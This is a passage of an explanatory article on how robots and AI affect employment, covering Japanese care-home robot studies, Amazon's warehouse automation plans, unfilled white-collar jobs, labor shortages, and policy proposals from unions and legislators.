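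All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts, fewer benefits and often part-time hours. The estimate for regular employees was negative, though too uncertain to show a decline. The survey also counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have grown without providing any more care.

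The 26% is also suspiciously large. The average home employed 80 people, so it implies about 20 more staff after a home acquired what was often a bed sensor. Revenue did not rise measurably, so it is hard to see how a home would have paid 20 more full-time workers. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, especially since Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, which followed the same homes over time, found increases in employment and retention.

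That research also found that robots complemented care workers. As robots took on more of certain tasks, workers spent more of their effort on "human touch" tasks, and homes used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. But the researchers' brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, reports more falls in homes with mobility robots, which help residents move around on their own.

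The Stanford center behind the study of 2017 data announced its journal publication in August 2026 under the title *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. "Without displacing workers" is fair for these machines, none of which could wash and dress a resident on its own. That limit may partly explain the good results in Japan. A humanoid that could do that work would take over the main part of a care worker's job.

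### From single-purpose machines to humanoids

The figure of 3.3 lost jobs per industrial robot doesn't apply to humanoids either. A welding robot does one task quickly all day. A humanoid that works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed does about as much as one full-time employee, so it would directly replace one person at most. Any further losses would have to come from weaker local spending or from competitors losing business.

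However, humanoids could affect far more occupations. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review from July, contrasts industrial robots, which affect the roughly 7.5% of workers in manufacturing, with legged robots that might eventually work in services. Services employ about 80% of the workforce in some developed economies. A factory worker who lost a job to a welding robot could look for one in a warehouse, a shop or a hospital laundry. A general-purpose robot could take jobs in all three, and no study of past robots has measured the effect of that on workers.

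Employers would probably adopt humanoid robots gradually, since current machines are slow and do few tasks. That would give workers more time to change jobs, but it would also make the change harder to notice, because employers could reduce their staff without dismissing anyone.

### Amazon's plan to hire fewer people

In October 2025 The New York Times published an investigation of Amazon's internal automation plans. Amazon's automation team suggested that the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, according to *Amazon ‘plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots’* (The Independent, 2025). That is about 13% of Amazon's American workforce, which *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) puts at almost 1.2 million. The longer-term aim was to automate around 75% of operations, which might remove the need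 to fill about 600,000 future jobs (Fortune, 2025).

The documents described slower hiring rather than mass dismissals, since nobody yet held the jobs in question. Many headlines still called this a plan to "replace" more than half a million workers. Slower hiring is much less harmful to current employees than dismissals, but it would still leave fewer jobs for people applying in 2030.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It also cited its plan to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season but declined to say how many of the jobs were full-time, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon robots may replace 500K-plus jobs in years ahead* (2025). Seasonal hiring is weak evidence about permanent jobs, since a company can hire more holiday workers while reducing its year-round staff.

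Amazon's side made a better argument in Fortune's interview about a hypothetical warehouse full of robots. The warehouse could employ a thousand people or more, because faster robots would bring in more orders, which would create more problems for people to solve. It would also need technicians, who earn more than the average employee. Even if this is true of one warehouse, the company as a whole could need fewer people. If each employee handles twice as many orders and total orders rise by half, Amazon needs 25% fewer employees.

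The people Amazon did dismiss that month worked in offices. *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) points out that the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, some 4% of its white-collar staff, just as its warehouse plans were in the news. News of robots for manual work and layoffs of office staff came at almost the same time, as it did at Meta six months later.

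Warehouses can shrink without layoffs because many of their employees leave every year. If a warehouse has *N* employees, a share *q* leaves each year and the manager hires *h* people, next year's staff is

*N*′ = (1 − *q*)*N* + *h*.

A warehouse with 1,000 employees, 30% of whom leave each year, has to hire 300 people a year to stay the same size. If robots let it hire only 200, the staff falls to 900 after one year and 830 after two, and eventually settles near 667. A third of the jobs disappear without any dismissals or severance pay, and the people who would have taken those jobs have no way of knowing it.

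Total employment may not fall at a growing company that uses robots. To measure the jobs lost, researchers have to estimate how many people the company would have employed without the robots, and that estimate depends heavily on what they assume about its growth.

### The missing office jobs

Office work in the United States already shows this kind of pattern. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research organization, and the nonprofit RAISE US, compares white-collar employment with its 2005 to 2019 growth trend. The economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that trend would have produced, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall consists of jobs that were never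 added. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them. Meta laid off workers and closed open roles at the same time, but reporters could interview only the people it laid off.

The report doesn't establish that AI caused the shortfall. It lists higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The timing is another reason for caution about AI's role. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, information and professional services began losing jobs in late 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared and few companies could have reorganized around it. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that pre-pandemic growth would have continued.

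Entry-level hiring provides somewhat more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. That would be expected if AI were doing routine tasks that companies used to give to beginners. But technology and finance companies, which use a lot of AI, also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from that of the earlier hiring, and neither explanation involves robots.

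### Labor shortages and low pay

Robot makers often answer fears about jobs by saying their machines will do work that employers can't find people to do. Population figures partly support this argument. Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, reports that the American working-age population has stopped growing and that blue-collar workers are in short supply. Immigration had kept the labor supply growing through 2024. Workers are also becoming more educated, which increases competition for office jobs just as fewer are available.

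Research by the job site Indeed points to the same mismatch. Indeed expects new graduates to keep choosing fields such as finance and information, according to HR Dive. In a scenario where AI replaces many tasks, unemployment in the information sector could reach 21.2% by 2032. A country could then have too many analysts and too few nursing assistants, and household robots would not help the analysts find work.

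Japan's shortage is further along. The government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and care has about twice as many openings per applicant as the Japanese labor market overall. But care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. Employers who pay so little for hard physical work are likely to have vacancies. Critics of the shortage argument conclude that many employers could find workers if they paid more.

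This objection is strong for any single employer but weaker for a whole country. A nursing home that raises its pay can attract people from shops and restaurants, which then have vacancies. If the working-age population is shrinking, higher wages mostly change which work goes undone. The Japanese government also sets nursing homes' prices, so the homes can't raise them to cover better pay. Workers also leave for reasons other than pay. About one in seven people who left care work cited lower back pain, which a lifting aid can help prevent.

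The objection is still right that workers lose something. When an employer can't fill a job, the people who do that job are in a good position to ask for more money. A robot that fills the vacancy weakens that position, even if it never replaces anyone. A fair test of a claimed shortage is whether the employer tried raising pay substantially before buying the machine.

### Proposals from unions and legislators

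Unions have mostly asked for rules that keep people working alongside the machines. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Its current contract prohibits fully automated equipment. Port employers argue that they need modern machinery to move more cargo through terminals with little room to expand.

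The Teamsters, a union of truck drivers, warehouse workers and others, supported California bills that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024, arguing that state regulators could already deal with the technology. A similar rule for humanoids would make it nearly impossible to save money by using them. In the cost example, a robot with a full-time human operator costs two and a half times the freight mover's wage for the same work.

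Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report AI's effects on their staffing to the Department of Labor. The reports would cover layoffs and also positions left unfilled, which are the hardest job losses to see. But companies would have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and Meta's shifting explanations for its own cuts suggest that those judgments could be unreliable.

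Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers with machines, with the money going to the affected workers. Supporters can point to the concentrated local losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found. But the tax would require a definition of a robot, and the one in their study leaves out elevators, cranes and textile looms, all of which replaced a great deal of labor. The tax would also miss people companies never hired because they had robots, unless officials could estimate how many people each company would otherwise have employed. The Spanish results suggest that companies discouraged from buying robots might also lose business to competitors abroad that had them.

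RAISE US prefers training and incentives. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, founded it with more than $500 million, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It is starting with state programs in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah to help people move into new careers, and exploring changes to corporate taxes that would encourage companies to keep people working. Its partners include Amazon and Microsoft, which gives it access to large employers but ties it to companies that profit from automation. Retraining is also less promising if it prepares warehouse workers for entry-level office jobs, where hiring is already weak.

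Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. Robot developers also hope to enter the care market, and better pay for carers would raise the price at which a robot could compete.
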